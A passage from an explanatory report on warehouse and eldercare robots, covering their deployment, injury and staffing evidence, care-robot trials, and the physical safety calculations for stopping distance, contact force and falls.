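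Amazon's expansion of Vulcan has been slow. Hogg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the robot was stowing items in Spokane, Washington, and being tested on the reverse task, picking, in Hamburg. At the time, Amazon planned to add sites in 2026, but by October 2026 Infobae gave 2027 as the date for wider use. Amazon also announced a ceiling-mounted system called Blue Jay in October 2025. AWSInsider listed it among the company's newer robots in November, but Amazon dropped it within six months of the announcement.

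### Humanoids under contract and at work

Digit, a humanoid robot, does paid work at GXO's warehouse in Georgia and had moved 100,000 totes by November 2025. This shows that a humanoid can repeat a useful task many times outside a laboratory, but calculating its speed would also require knowing how many robots shared the job and for how long. For comparison, one Vulcan station working at its average speed would stow 100,000 items in about 450 hours, or 22 days of 20 hours each, although a tote is heavier and more awkward to handle than most single items.

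Agility Robotics and GXO have not published how often people intervene, how Digit's speed compares with a person's, or what each moved tote costs. GXO presumably has these figures, and in October 2026 it agreed to put Digit into two more American warehouses (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). The expansion is some evidence of Digit's value, but GXO may also be paying to learn about a technology it expects to need later.

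The larger deployments are still being planned. In November 2026 GXO signed an agreement with Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), wider trials in working warehouses will begin in 2027 and cover picking, moving cases and totes, packing and sorting. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. A deployment of 1,000 would average at most one robot per GXO site.

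| Robot | Task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's shelf carriers | Bring shelves to people | Routine use, most of a fleet of a million |
| Vulcan | Stow and pick items | At work in Spokane and Hamburg, wider use planned for 2027 |
| STARK (Amazon) | Move full totes from conveyors to carts | First piloted in Barcelona, 15 European sites planned by 2027 |
| Digit | Move totes | At work for GXO in Georgia, two more sites planned for 2027 |
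| Apollo at GXO | Picking, packing, sorting, moving totes | Agreement signed, wider trials from 2027 |

STARK is a problem for humanoid makers because it does much the same work as Digit without being a general-purpose humanoid. If Digit only ever moves totes, it has to compete with machines built only for that task.

### How many jobs one robot does

There is no public evidence that any robot now at work can do several different tasks at one site, or learn a new one without months of engineering.

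Vulcan handles a very wide range of objects but does only one task with them. Hudson and colleagues chose specialised machines over fewer, more general ones because specialised machines are more reliable and can work at the same time. A person stowing a book uses two hands to open the bands, make room and insert the book, while Vulcan has separate hardware for each step. Amazon also uses specialised machines across whole warehouses. It says its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, uses eight different robotic systems.

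Digit comes closer to being one body for many jobs, but its known work in Georgia is all tote handling, which is nearer to level 1 on Wang and Sun's scale (a single task) than to level 3 (different kinds of task). The Apptronik trials could provide better evidence, since they cover several kinds of work. A single Apollo that switched from packing to sorting without an engineer reprogramming it would be much stronger evidence of generality than separate Apollos each doing one job, which would mean little.

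Nobody has published how long it takes to add a task at a working site. Generalist needed about one hour of robot data to teach GEN-1 a task, but a warehouse operator also has to connect the robot to the stock system, check that the new task is safe and find rare failures that show up only after thousands of attempts. For stowing, Amazon ran public competitions from 2015 to 2017 in which teams' robots had to pick and stow tens of different items. Vulcan reached a working warehouse about eight years after the last competition and still drops nearly four items in every hundred attempts. Better learning methods may shorten the process, but collecting the hour of training data is likely to be a small part of the total time.

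### Lighter work at a faster pace

Robots can injure workers without touching them, by changing the work left for people to do. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe injuries.

The study drew partly on records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. GeekWire describes weekly internal safety records with the same coverage, which the investigative newsroom Reveal obtained from Amazon. Simply comparing warehouses with and without robots would confuse the effect of robots with the effects of every other difference, such as size or age. A working-paper version by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) lists difference-in-differences-in-differences, a method that reduces this problem.

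The method compares changes in injury rates instead of their levels. In an invented example, strains per 1,000 workers rise from 10 to 16 in busy weeks at robotic sites, and from 10 to 12 at conventional ones. Differences between the sites that stay the same all year cannot explain why the rise is 4 larger at the robotic sites. A further comparison, perhaps between types of injury, can rule out more explanations. But if robotic sites take on more inexperienced staff in busy weeks, researchers could still wrongly attribute those workers' injuries to the robots.

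According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an injury counted as severe if it caused someone to miss work, as with broken bones or bad falls. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties instead. The classification therefore depends partly on whether the employer has lighter work available. If robotic warehouses have more of it, an injury that would send someone home from a conventional site, and so count as severe, may count as non-severe at a robotic one because the worker stays on. This could explain some of the contrast, although less heavy lifting probably contributes too.

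We can't tell from the two percentages whether robotic sites have more injuries overall, because that depends on the share of injuries that are severe. If a conventional site had 100 injuries, half of them severe, the robotic equivalent would have 40% fewer severe injuries (30) and 77% more non-severe ones (88.5), for a total of 118.5. The total falls only if more than about 66 of the original 100 are severe. Many people would accept extra sprains in exchange for fewer broken bones, but repetitive strain can last for years.

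Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace of work. The increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, and the winter holidays. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some reported having to pick items two to three times as fast as colleagues elsewhere. The posts cannot establish average quotas, since nobody checked them and people with complaints may post more often, but they make it plausible that the faster pace contributes to injuries. Robots remove the walk between shelves, which is tiring but gives workers' arms and backs a rest from reaching.

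Amazon's own research supports the same mechanism. Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims* describes two internal projects from 2020 and 2021, which a Senate committee reported on in December 2024. One estimated how many repetitive movements workers could make before their risk of injury became substantial, and found that existing quotas exceeded that limit. The other linked working speed to injuries. Both recommended a slower pace, which executives rejected. Amazon replied that the documents were out of date and that conditions had improved.

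A robot that brings shelves quickly makes a high quota possible, but managers still choose the quota. They could use part of the time saved for rest, or have workers rotate between tasks. Productivity figures may hide a rise in injuries. If workers handle twice as many items and suffer 77% more non-severe injuries, the number of these injuries per item falls by about 11%, even though each worker's risk goes up.

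The study's data also predate the robots that now attract most attention. Amazon began testing Robin in 2021 and introduced Proteus in 2022 and Vulcan in 2025. The results therefore mostly concern shelf carriers and the jobs around them, and may not apply to robot arms, let alone humanoids.

### The dispute over injury rates

Amazon and its critics both cite figures as evidence on whether robots make warehouses safer. Amazon reports that between 2019 and 2025 its worldwide rate of recordable injuries, which need more than basic first aid, fell by 43%, and its rate of injuries that cause someone to miss work fell by 70%. The company added many robots during that period, but it also spent more than $2.5 billion on safety, including training and better-designed workstations. Because the figures do not separate robotic from conventional sites, they do not show how much of the decline, if any,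 is due to robots.

The classification problem also arises in the figures for Amazon's American warehouses. The recordable rate fell by 39% and the lost-time rate by 79%, so the share of recorded injuries that kept people off work dropped to about a third of its earlier level (0.21 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.34). Injuries may have become milder, or more injured people may have been given light duties instead of time off.

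Amazon has published one direct comparison, reporting that in 2022 both injury rates were lower at its robotic sites than at its other sites. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found the opposite for earlier years. According to its analysis, as quoted by OnLabor, robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at non-robotic sites. The coalition's *Primed for Pain* suggests that the way Amazon uses automation to maximise speed may be raising its injury rates. According to iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*, Amazon objects that the coalition's data, from 2017 to 2020, are old. That objection applies equally to the favourable part of the study by Burtch and colleagues.

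The coalition's finding of a 54% higher rate of serious injuries and Burtch and colleagues' finding of 40% fewer severe injuries could both be right if the coalition counts injuries that lead to light duties as serious, since Burtch and colleagues count them as non-severe. Infobae reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who led the Senate investigation, cited internal Amazon data showing a 28% higher injury rate at robotic sites. That conflicts with Amazon's statement about 2022 unless the two cover different years or kinds of injury.

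None of these comparisons isolates the effect of robots. Amazon chooses which buildings to automate, and it may choose larger and busier ones, where injuries would be more common anyway. If it automates new buildings first, they may have better equipment but less experienced staff. The coalition more recently found that serious injury rates at Amazon's American warehouses in 2024 were nearly double those elsewhere in the industry, but this is even weaker evidence about robots because it compares companies.

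BBC's *Amazon warehouse robots 'increase staff injuries'* reports that Reveal counted nearly 400 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day 2019, the worst week of that year. Amazon answered that it employs more people at such times and that injuries per worker stayed stable or even fell. The count alone cannot rule this out, because calculating a worker's risk also requires the number of hours worked.

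Amazon could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing injuries and hours worked for each site and task, along with the dates when robots arrived and quotas changed. It could also introduce robots at randomly chosen stations first, while keeping quotas fixed. Its engineers already assigned shelving units at random to compare two versions of Vulcan's planner. A similar trial with workers could show whether having robots handle the top shelves prevents shoulder injuries and falls from ladders, or whether workers who stow the middle shelves get hurt more often because they repeat the same movement all day.

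## Robots in eldercare: tasks, trials and effects on care

The most common robot in Japanese nursing homes is a sensor that alerts staff when someone has got out of bed or fallen. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 15% of homes used such devices in 2017, while fewer than 8% had any machine to help lift residents. Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as something that senses, decides and takes physical action, and an alarm barely meets the last condition. Much of the evidence about "care robots" therefore concerns devices quite unlike AIREC.

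Care robots do four main kinds of work, and these had reached different stages by late 2026:

| Work | In regular use | On trial or in laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Bed and fall sensors | A humanoid that patrols a care home (trial) |
| Companionship | Robotic pets and dolls, some talking robots | Most talking humanoids (short trials) |
| Chores | Cooking and delivery machines at some sites | Folding laundry (trial), fetching medication in an unfamiliar kitchen (laboratory) |
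| Lifting and moving | Aids that a care worker wears or operates | Humanoids that lift a person by themselves (laboratory) |

### Monitoring

Monitoring devices collect information and leave the physical work to people. At a Tokyo care fair in October 2026, the manufacturer Paramount Bed showed an under-mattress sensor that records sleep, a detector for soiled nappies and a log of toilet visits, all linked so staff can check them together. *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은* (서, 2026) also describes a neck sensor that detects the sound of swallowing. Specialists can use the recordings to adjust a person's food, because food or saliva that enters the airway can cause pneumonia.

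Monitoring robots are useful if they save staff from checking on people who are fine. But they can't do physical care such as changing a nappy, and false alarms cause unnecessary visits. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said that the devices reduced their psychological burden, and 32% said that they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. Managers' more positive view may partly reflect differences in the questions, but managers also don't usually do the night rounds, so they may know less about how the devices affect that work.

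### Companionship

Paro is a robotic baby harp seal that weighs about as much as a newborn child. It has five sensors, moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and makes seal noises when someone strokes or talks to it. Care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia, often where a live animal would be impractical.

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest randomised trial of Paro, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. The researchers randomly assigned whole facilities because residents of the same building might otherwise have shared the robots. Nine facilities received Paro, ten received an identical seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued with usual care. Participants in the two seal groups each had a seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week, for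 ten weeks.

The best part of the design is the Paro seal with its robotic features disabled. If Paro is better than usual care, the reason might be the robotics or just that people enjoy holding something soft. Comparing the working seal with the disabled one isolates the effect of the robotics.

The table gives the effects after ten weeks as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. It shows only statistically significant differences.

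| Outcome | Paro against disabled seal | Paro against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | no seal to look at |
| Talking to or about it | 0.29 | no seal to talk to |
| More pleasure | none | 0.20 |
| Less time with a neutral expression | none | 0.18 |
| Less agitation, on video | none | 0.12 |
| Less agitation, as rated by staff | none | none |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.61 means the average person with Paro scored higher than about 73% of those with the disabled seal, where 50% would mean no difference. A d of 0.12 means only 55%. So the robotics held people's attention, but the trial found no clear benefit to mood or agitation from them. The disabled seal also reduced neutral expressions compared with usual care, by about as much as Paro did.

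The video measure of agitation compared the 15 minutes with the seal to the 15 minutes before, while the staff ratings covered the previous two weeks. A reasonable interpretation is that Paro calms people slightly while they hold it, but that 45 minutes a week is too little to change their behaviour the rest of the time. However, people with Paro showed more anger than those in usual care in the first and fifth weeks (d of 0.20 and 0.26), though the difference was no longer clear by the tenth.

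Paro may still help caregivers. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) assigned six group homes to one or three sessions a week for a month. Among the 85 participants, three sessions reduced caregivers' burden significantly more than one did. The reduction in symptom severity was not statistically significant. The trial cannot show that a cheaper object would have helped less, because it had no group without Paro and none with a switched-off Paro.

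Other companion robots have reached more people, with less evidence that they help. New York State's Office for the Aging has given ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, to hundreds of older residents, and South Korean local governments have distributed thousands of Hyodol, a talking doll, mostly to people who live alone. Public bodies are clearly willing to pay for companion robots, but the number distributed doesn't show whether they reduce loneliness more than regular phone calls would.

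Abi is a colourful humanoid that talks, sings, dances and remembers the people it meets. In April 2026 its maker, Andromeda Robotics, and the non-profit provider mecwacare finished deploying 22 Abis in all of mecwacare's residential homes in Victoria, Australia, which have more than 1,500 residents. That is about 68 residents per robot. If each robot spent ten hours a day on individual visits, each resident would get less than nine minutes a day, so Abi's contribution probably depends on group activities.

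HelloCare's *Australia’s largest rollout of humanoid companion robots signals new era* (2026) reports that 74% of staff noticed less agitation among residents when Abi was present. The figure comes from the manufacturer's internal research and is based on staff impressions. Staff ratings and video disagreed in the Paro trial, so it would be unwise to treat the 74% as a measured effect on residents.

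Researchers at UC Davis have started a more careful study of Abi in a Californian dementia unit. They will observe up to 25 residents for a year and listen to staff and families. The length is useful because people may enjoy the robot at first and later lose interest. But the researchers are observing ordinary use and not assigning anyone to go without Abi, so they will learn more about how people adapt to the robot than about whether it improves their health.

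Most earlier studies of humanoids were much shorter. In *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (2026), Cui, Li and colleagues found 59 studies published up to April 2025. Of these, 34 had 25 participants or fewer, and only four were randomised controlled trials. Among the 55 that reported a duration, 30 lasted a week or less and four lasted more than 24 weeks. Social interaction was the most common function, in 23 studies, followed by cognitive training in 15. One study tested handing objects over, and lifting a person is not among the 16 functions listed. Apart from the ethical objections to companion humanoids, the case for them therefore rests largely on small, short studies in which the robot was still a novelty.

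### Chores

Chores are a more promising place to start with general-purpose robots, because dropping a shirt is much less serious than dropping a person. At the same Tokyo fair, an employee remotely controlled a robot called Ena as it shook out a T-shirt, folded it, put it into a tote bag and closed the zip. Ena's developer, Enactic, is teaching it cleaning and laundry so that it can take over work that does not require care staff. Ena is still in development and trials.

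In the simplest case, a remotely operated robot doesn't save labour, because it replaces one person folding shirts with another who folds them more slowly. It could still help by letting the operator live where workers are easier to find, and recordings of the work could later be used to train a policy to do the task alone. The labour saved by remote operation would depend on how many robots one operator can supervise at once. With one operator per robot, a care home only moves the work elsewhere and also has to pay for the machine.

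The start-up donut robotics wants its two-legged humanoid, cinnamon, to do a different chore, answering calls for help. The robot has been on trial since July 2026 in one home run by Charm Care, which operates more than 100 in Japan. Charm Care has since agreed to buy ¥300 million of the start-up's shares. According to the companies' press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), the robot can already patrol, and the companies are about to start developing its response to nurse calls. A resident would press a button and state a request, and the robot would come to help.

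How much staff time the robot saves depends on why residents call. A robot that can fetch a blanket would spare staff a walk. But if most residents call because they need the toilet, a care worker has to come anyway, and the robot only adds a delay. The companies could find out before building anything by counting the reasons for calls over a few weeks.

### Lifting and moving people

Staff want help with lifting more than with almost anything else. Japanese care workers lift patients about 40 times a day on average, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026). The machines in regular use assist with this work but do not take it over. In 2017, 4.7% of the homes studied by Eggleston and colleagues had wearable aids, which support a worker's body during a lift, and 3.3% had other transfer aids. More than 85% of the managers they later surveyed agreed that each type reduces the physical burden.

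Even complete success here would solve only part of the staffing problem. In a Japanese government survey, 14.3% of people who had left care work gave lower back pain as a reason. Low pay is another problem, as care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen.

Researchers have long worked on robots that do the whole lift. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, built RIBA around 2008 and gave it a rounded bear's face to put patients at ease. In 2011, RIBA-II earned a Guinness World Record as the first prototype robot able to lift a patient from a bed or wheelchair. Its successor, Robear, followed in 2015 with the same kind of face and weighed 140 kg, down from RIBA-II's 230 kg. Newspapers used pictures of Robear to illustrate the future of Japanese care.

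None of these robots became a product that care homes routinely use, probably for practical reasons. A caregiver had to stay with RIBA during a transfer, so the robot spared the caregiver's back but did not free them for other work. A machine that heavy also has to fit beside a bed, and it costs a great deal to build and maintain. A hoist already takes the weight with far fewer parts that can fail. A successful demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability. If a robot made one serious mistake in 10,000 lifts, a home that used it for 100 lifts a day would expect a serious mistake about every 100 days.

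AIREC, which has transferred a mannequin, is the latest in this line. The research programme behind it next aims to build a robot that can change a nappy by 2030. Chinese companies are moving faster to market. One in Shenzhen sells humanoid care robots for toileting, bathing, feeding and transfers, and similar machines are on trial in care homes and community centres. 凤凰网 writes that such machines reduce strain on staff and the risk of falls, but gives no trial results to support this.

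### China's pilot programme

In June 2025 two Chinese ministries announced a programme of eldercare robot trials to run until 2027. *Elderly care gets robot trial boost* (Cheng, 2025) lists the minimum requirements. Each trial must last at least six months. A trial in private homes needs at least 200 robots in 200 families, and one in residential communities or nursing homes needs at least 20 robots in 20 sites. Companies must have their products tested and certified before the trial and station maintenance staff at the sites.

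These rules are demanding compared with the research on humanoids, most of which involved 25 people or fewer. Six months is also long enough for the novelty to wear off. But 20 robots in 20 nursing homes could mean one robot per home, which is too few to change how a home organises its shifts. The rules may also make the robots look safer than they are. Only nursing homes with no safety incidents in the past three years can take part, and a company loses its place if there is an accident. These conditions protect residents but give everyone involved a reason not to report minor harm.

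An experiment at a community centre in Beijing E-Town, a district with many robotics companies, gives an early idea of what older people want from robots. The centre opened in March 2026 and had tried 43 robots by late April. It withdrew about ten for modification after users complained or made suggestions. A life-size humanoid modelled on the poet Su Dongpo, which cost more than 600,000 yuan and could recite verse, lasted only a few days because almost nobody used it after the first try. The massage robots were fully booked, and one therapist could supervise three or four at a time.

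The centre's managers and suppliers provided most of this information to Asia News Network's *Beijing facility successfully conducts robot trial of smart eldercare* (2026), which helps explain its cheerful tone. The full bookings for massages are weak evidence of what people would pay, because the subsidised price of 68 yuan an hour is well below the market rate. The withdrawals are more convincing, since people running a showroom have little reason to advertise its failures. One supplier learned from an 80-year-old visitor that its walking aid needed to help with stairs, not level ground.

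Most of the visitors were well enough to travel there. One 74-year-old woman rode a bus for an hour to have lunch, and said she would return for the food, not the robots. People who cannot leave their beds have different needs, and the robot customers request most, which involves close physical contact, is not yet widely available. The supplier says developers are most cautious about physical assistance.

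Nursing homes elsewhere in China have had more ordinary problems. In Qingdao, a voice-controlled bed did not respond when a resident said in dialect that they wanted to lean back for a bit, because it recognised only standard commands such as "raise the headrest". The manufacturer then worked with a language-model company to improve it. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) also reports that capable care robots still cost more than human carers. Better language models can quickly improve how the beds understand speech, but the difference in cost depends on hardware, maintenance and wages.

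### Staffing in 857 nursing homes

If robots help, care homes that have them should find it easier to keep staff. Eggleston and colleagues, economists at Stanford, the University of Tokyo and Notre Dame, tested this with a 2017 national survey. Of the 857 homes in their sample, 26% had at least one robot.

Comparing care homes that have robots with those that don't could mislead, because homes do not buy robots at random. A home may buy one because it cannot find staff, which would make robots look as if they caused shortages. A rich, well-managed home may buy one because it can afford to, which would make robots look better than they are.

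The economists got around this with an instrumental variable, something that changes whether a home buys a robot but has no other effect on its staffing. They used subsidies. From 2015 some of Japan's 47 prefectures began paying half the price of a care robot, typically up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and some planned to subsidise many more robots than others. An invented example shows how the method works:

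1. In prefectures with small subsidies, 20% of homes have robots, and the average home has 40 care workers.
2. In prefectures with large subsidies, 30% have robots, and the average is 41.
3. If the subsidy affects staffing only through robots, the extra 10% of homes with robots must account for the whole difference.
4. The effect per home with robots is therefore (41 − 40) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20) = 10 care workers.

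The real calculation also adjusts for the size and type of home, residents' needs, management practices and local labour markets. It produced much larger effects than the simple comparison, which made the same adjustments:

| Outcome for homes with robots | Simple comparison | Subsidy method |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4% more | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All staff | 6% more | 26% more |
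| Chance that the manager calls retention a problem | 2 points lower | 26 points lower |

All the results in the last column are statistically significant. The increase came entirely from non-regular staff, who have temporary or flexible contracts and often work part-time. There was no clear change in the number of regular staff.

The direction of these results is believable, but their size is not. The percentages treat differences in logarithms as percentage changes, which is accurate only for small changes. For non-regular care workers, the estimate is 1.062. Eggleston and colleagues describe this as roughly a doubling from an average of 12, but e^1.062 is about 2.9, so the number of workers would nearly triple, adding almost 23 people. A few bed sensors or lifting aids seem unlikely to have brought in that many.

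Step 4 of the invented example divides by a small number, so if generous prefectures had slightly better staffing for reasons unrelated to robots, the estimated effect of robots would include ten times that difference. The economists found that prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar, and they controlled for other subsidies aimed at securing workers. Those checks make the direction of the effect more credible, but they can't rule out every difference. The retention result is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 50 percentage points.

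A home that employs more people may not provide more care. If it replaces one person working 40 hours with two working 20, it has one more employee but the same total hours. The survey did not record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be zero. Part-time work may still be better for workers who want it, but it comes with fewer benefits.

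Stanford's Shorenstein APARC titled its summary of the study *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. The study did not measure care quality directly, but inferred from better retention and the larger number of nurses that quality had probably not suffered.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a companion study by an overlapping team, has better evidence on that point. It followed homes between 2020 and 2022 and recorded which robots they used and for which tasks. Homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, the wounds that develop when someone lies in one position too long. Their care workers also shifted effort towards tasks that need a human touch. These are correlations, and they may arise because better-run homes are more likely to buy robots.

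In the companion study, the link with employment was strongest for monitoring robots, which were also the most common type in 2017. Neither study is about humanoids or learned policies for moving people. A government can learn a good deal from this research about whether to subsidise bed sensors, but little about whether to subsidise a successor to AIREC.

### How robots can add work

The anthropologist James Wright reached a gloomier conclusion in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), based on fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home that tried Paro, a lifting machine called Hug and a talking humanoid called Pepper. Staff had to move, set up, clean and put away the robots, and explain them to residents. They soon stopped using Hug because they found it cumbersome. They had to supervise Paro because some residents became very attached to it or tried to take it apart. When Pepper led exercises, a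 care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements to get residents to join in.

Wright studied one home closely, so he could see work that a national survey misses, but he could not tell how typical the home was. Eggleston and colleagues compared hundreds of homes but recorded only whether each had adopted a robot, so a lifting machine left in a cupboard could count the same as one in daily use. They also cite other research that found new work of the kind Wright describes, including maintenance, troubleshooting and helping residents deal with the robots.

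The two findings can both be right because they mostly concern different machines. Once installed, a bed sensor works in the background, and it can save staff a walk down the corridor each time it shows that a resident is asleep. Hug, Paro and Pepper each need a staff member nearby during use. We expect a study mostly of sensors to report better results than a study of those three.

Wright and the economists also measured different things. If lifting someone takes two minutes by hand and four with a machine, a care worker who does 40 lifts a day would spend an extra 80 minutes on them. But the same worker might avoid back pain and stay in the job for another five years. Wright's record of extra work and the economists' record of better retention would both be correct. The home might also have to hire a part-time worker to cover the 80 minutes, which would appear in the survey as a job created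 by a robot.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on staffing. If a manager buys the machine and adds staff to cover the extra time, workers get lighter lifts and residents lose nothing. If the manager expects the machine to save time and keeps the same number of people on the shift, staff will have to take the 80 minutes from other care, such as conversation or help with meals, or go back to lifting by hand.

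## Contact, falls and safe stopping

If a robot loses its grip on someone 80 cm above the floor, the person lands about 0.4 seconds later at roughly 4 metres per second. AIREC's controller runs at 30 steps a second in simulation, and at that rate it would have 12 steps in which to respond. The CLIFT system plans a humanoid's arm movements 1.6 seconds at a time, so it might not respond before the person lands.

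When a robot makes a wrong movement, the energy goes into whatever is in the way before anyone can check the robot's decision. This can cause an injury that can't be undone, such as a broken hip. Software agents can do lasting damage too, but a deleted file often has a backup, and a lawyer can read a draft contract before anyone signs it.

### When switching off is dangerous

A safe state is a condition that a machine can enter after a fault without endangering anyone. For a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, this usually means standing still with the power off and brakes holding the joints. A "category 0" emergency stop cuts the power immediately, while a "category 1" stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to a halt, then cuts the power.

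A two-legged robot has no such state while standing, because it must constantly correct its balance to stay upright. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem in successive versions of Digit. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, which created a new hazard because Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed. Later versions have an onboard safety controller and use a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling over.

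A controlled stop is a clear improvement, but it needs working motors, a charged battery and working balance software. It will help if someone presses the button because a tote has jammed, but it may not if the balance software has crashed.

Stopping safely is harder for a robot that is holding a person, even if it has a stable base. If it cuts the power and has no brakes, it drops them. If it locks its joints, they hang in its arms, possibly in pain, until someone works out how to free them. Lowering them onto the bed is usually the best response, but the robot needs working motors and sensors and a clear view of the bed to do that. Designers could duplicate the motors and sensors so that the robot can finish the lift after a fault, as aircraft designers do with flight controls, but the duplicates add weight and cost. A hoist can hold a person without power, and a carer can operate it by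 hand to lower them.

### How far away is far enough

One classic protection is to stop the robot before anyone can reach it. ISO set out the calculation in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how ISO has since built much of that document into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

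S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + u

where:

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches;
- t_r is the time the robot takes to react, and t_s the time it then takes to stop;
- v_r is the robot's speed, so v_r t_r is how far it travels before it starts to brake;
- d_s is how far it travels while braking;
- u is an allowance for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and for how far a hand can reach past a sensor before the sensor detects it.

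Designers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.5, the person covers 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 0.10 m while it reacts and 0.25 m while it brakes steadily. With an allowance of 0.15 m for uncertainty, the required separation is 1.46 m. A robot that has to keep this distance from everyone who passes will stop often in a narrow aisle.

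The calculation assumes that a stopped robot is harmless. That is reasonable for an arm on a pedestal, but a standing humanoid can still topple and reach about as far as it is tall. The newest Digit is 1.81 m tall, so it could hit someone 1.46 m away. A humanoid may also take longer to stop safely. If it needs 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, the person's share of the distance alone grows to 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 m.

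For a robot that lifts or washes someone, the required distance is zero, and this protection is no use at all.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

The other classic protection allows contact but limits its force. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for each region of the body, and Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO moved the method unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025. They derive the permitted speed as follows:

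1. Treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k.
2. When the tissue is most compressed, both masses are moving at the same speed. The energy that has gone into the tissue is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. A spring under a force F stores an energy of F²/2k.
4. Setting the two energies equal, with F as the highest permitted force, gives the highest permitted speed:

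v = F / √(μk)

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The 140 N limit applies to sustained pressure. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a limit of 280 N for the first half second after impact.

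Suppose that a robot arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries nothing. The basic method in the standard counts half of the robot's mass, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains, so m_R is 10 kg. Then μ = (10 × 40)/(10 + 40) = 8 kg, and

v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

If the person has their back to a wall and cannot move away, the calculation uses the robot's full 10 kg. If the arm can also keep pressing for more than half a second, the 140 N limit applies, and the permitted speed drops to 140/√(10 × 25,000) = 0.28 m/s.

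The robot has to be this slow before it touches anyone, because stopping after the motors register a collision does little to reduce the first peak of force, as *A General Safety Framework* also notes. But always moving this slowly wastes time when nobody is near, so some researchers combine the two protections and let the robot speed up when people are far away.

Padding also helps, because a softer surface lowers k. In one configuration from the study of soft skins, allowing for the skin's give raised the calculated speed limit from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s. Few humanoid makers use padding. An IEEE study group found that all but two of the makers it surveyed covered their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*).

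The permitted speed also depends on what the robot is carrying. An arm moving at 0.63 m/s may be acceptable with a rubber gripper but dangerous with a screwdriver. This is one reason the 2025 standard, as Zanella and colleagues explain, now treats only particular applications as collaborative, not robots themselves.

### The energy in a fall

A falling robot releases an energy of E = mgh, where m is its mass, g is 9.81 m/s² and h is how far its centre of mass drops. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's report is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If the centre of mass drops by 0.8 m:

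- A 65 kg humanoid releases 65 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 510 joules.
- A 90 kg humanoid releases 90 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 710 joules.

Even the lighter robot's fall releases about as much energy as a 10 kg sack of rice dropped from 5 metres. That is more than 300 times the energy corresponding to the chest limit of 280 N, which is 280²/(2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules.

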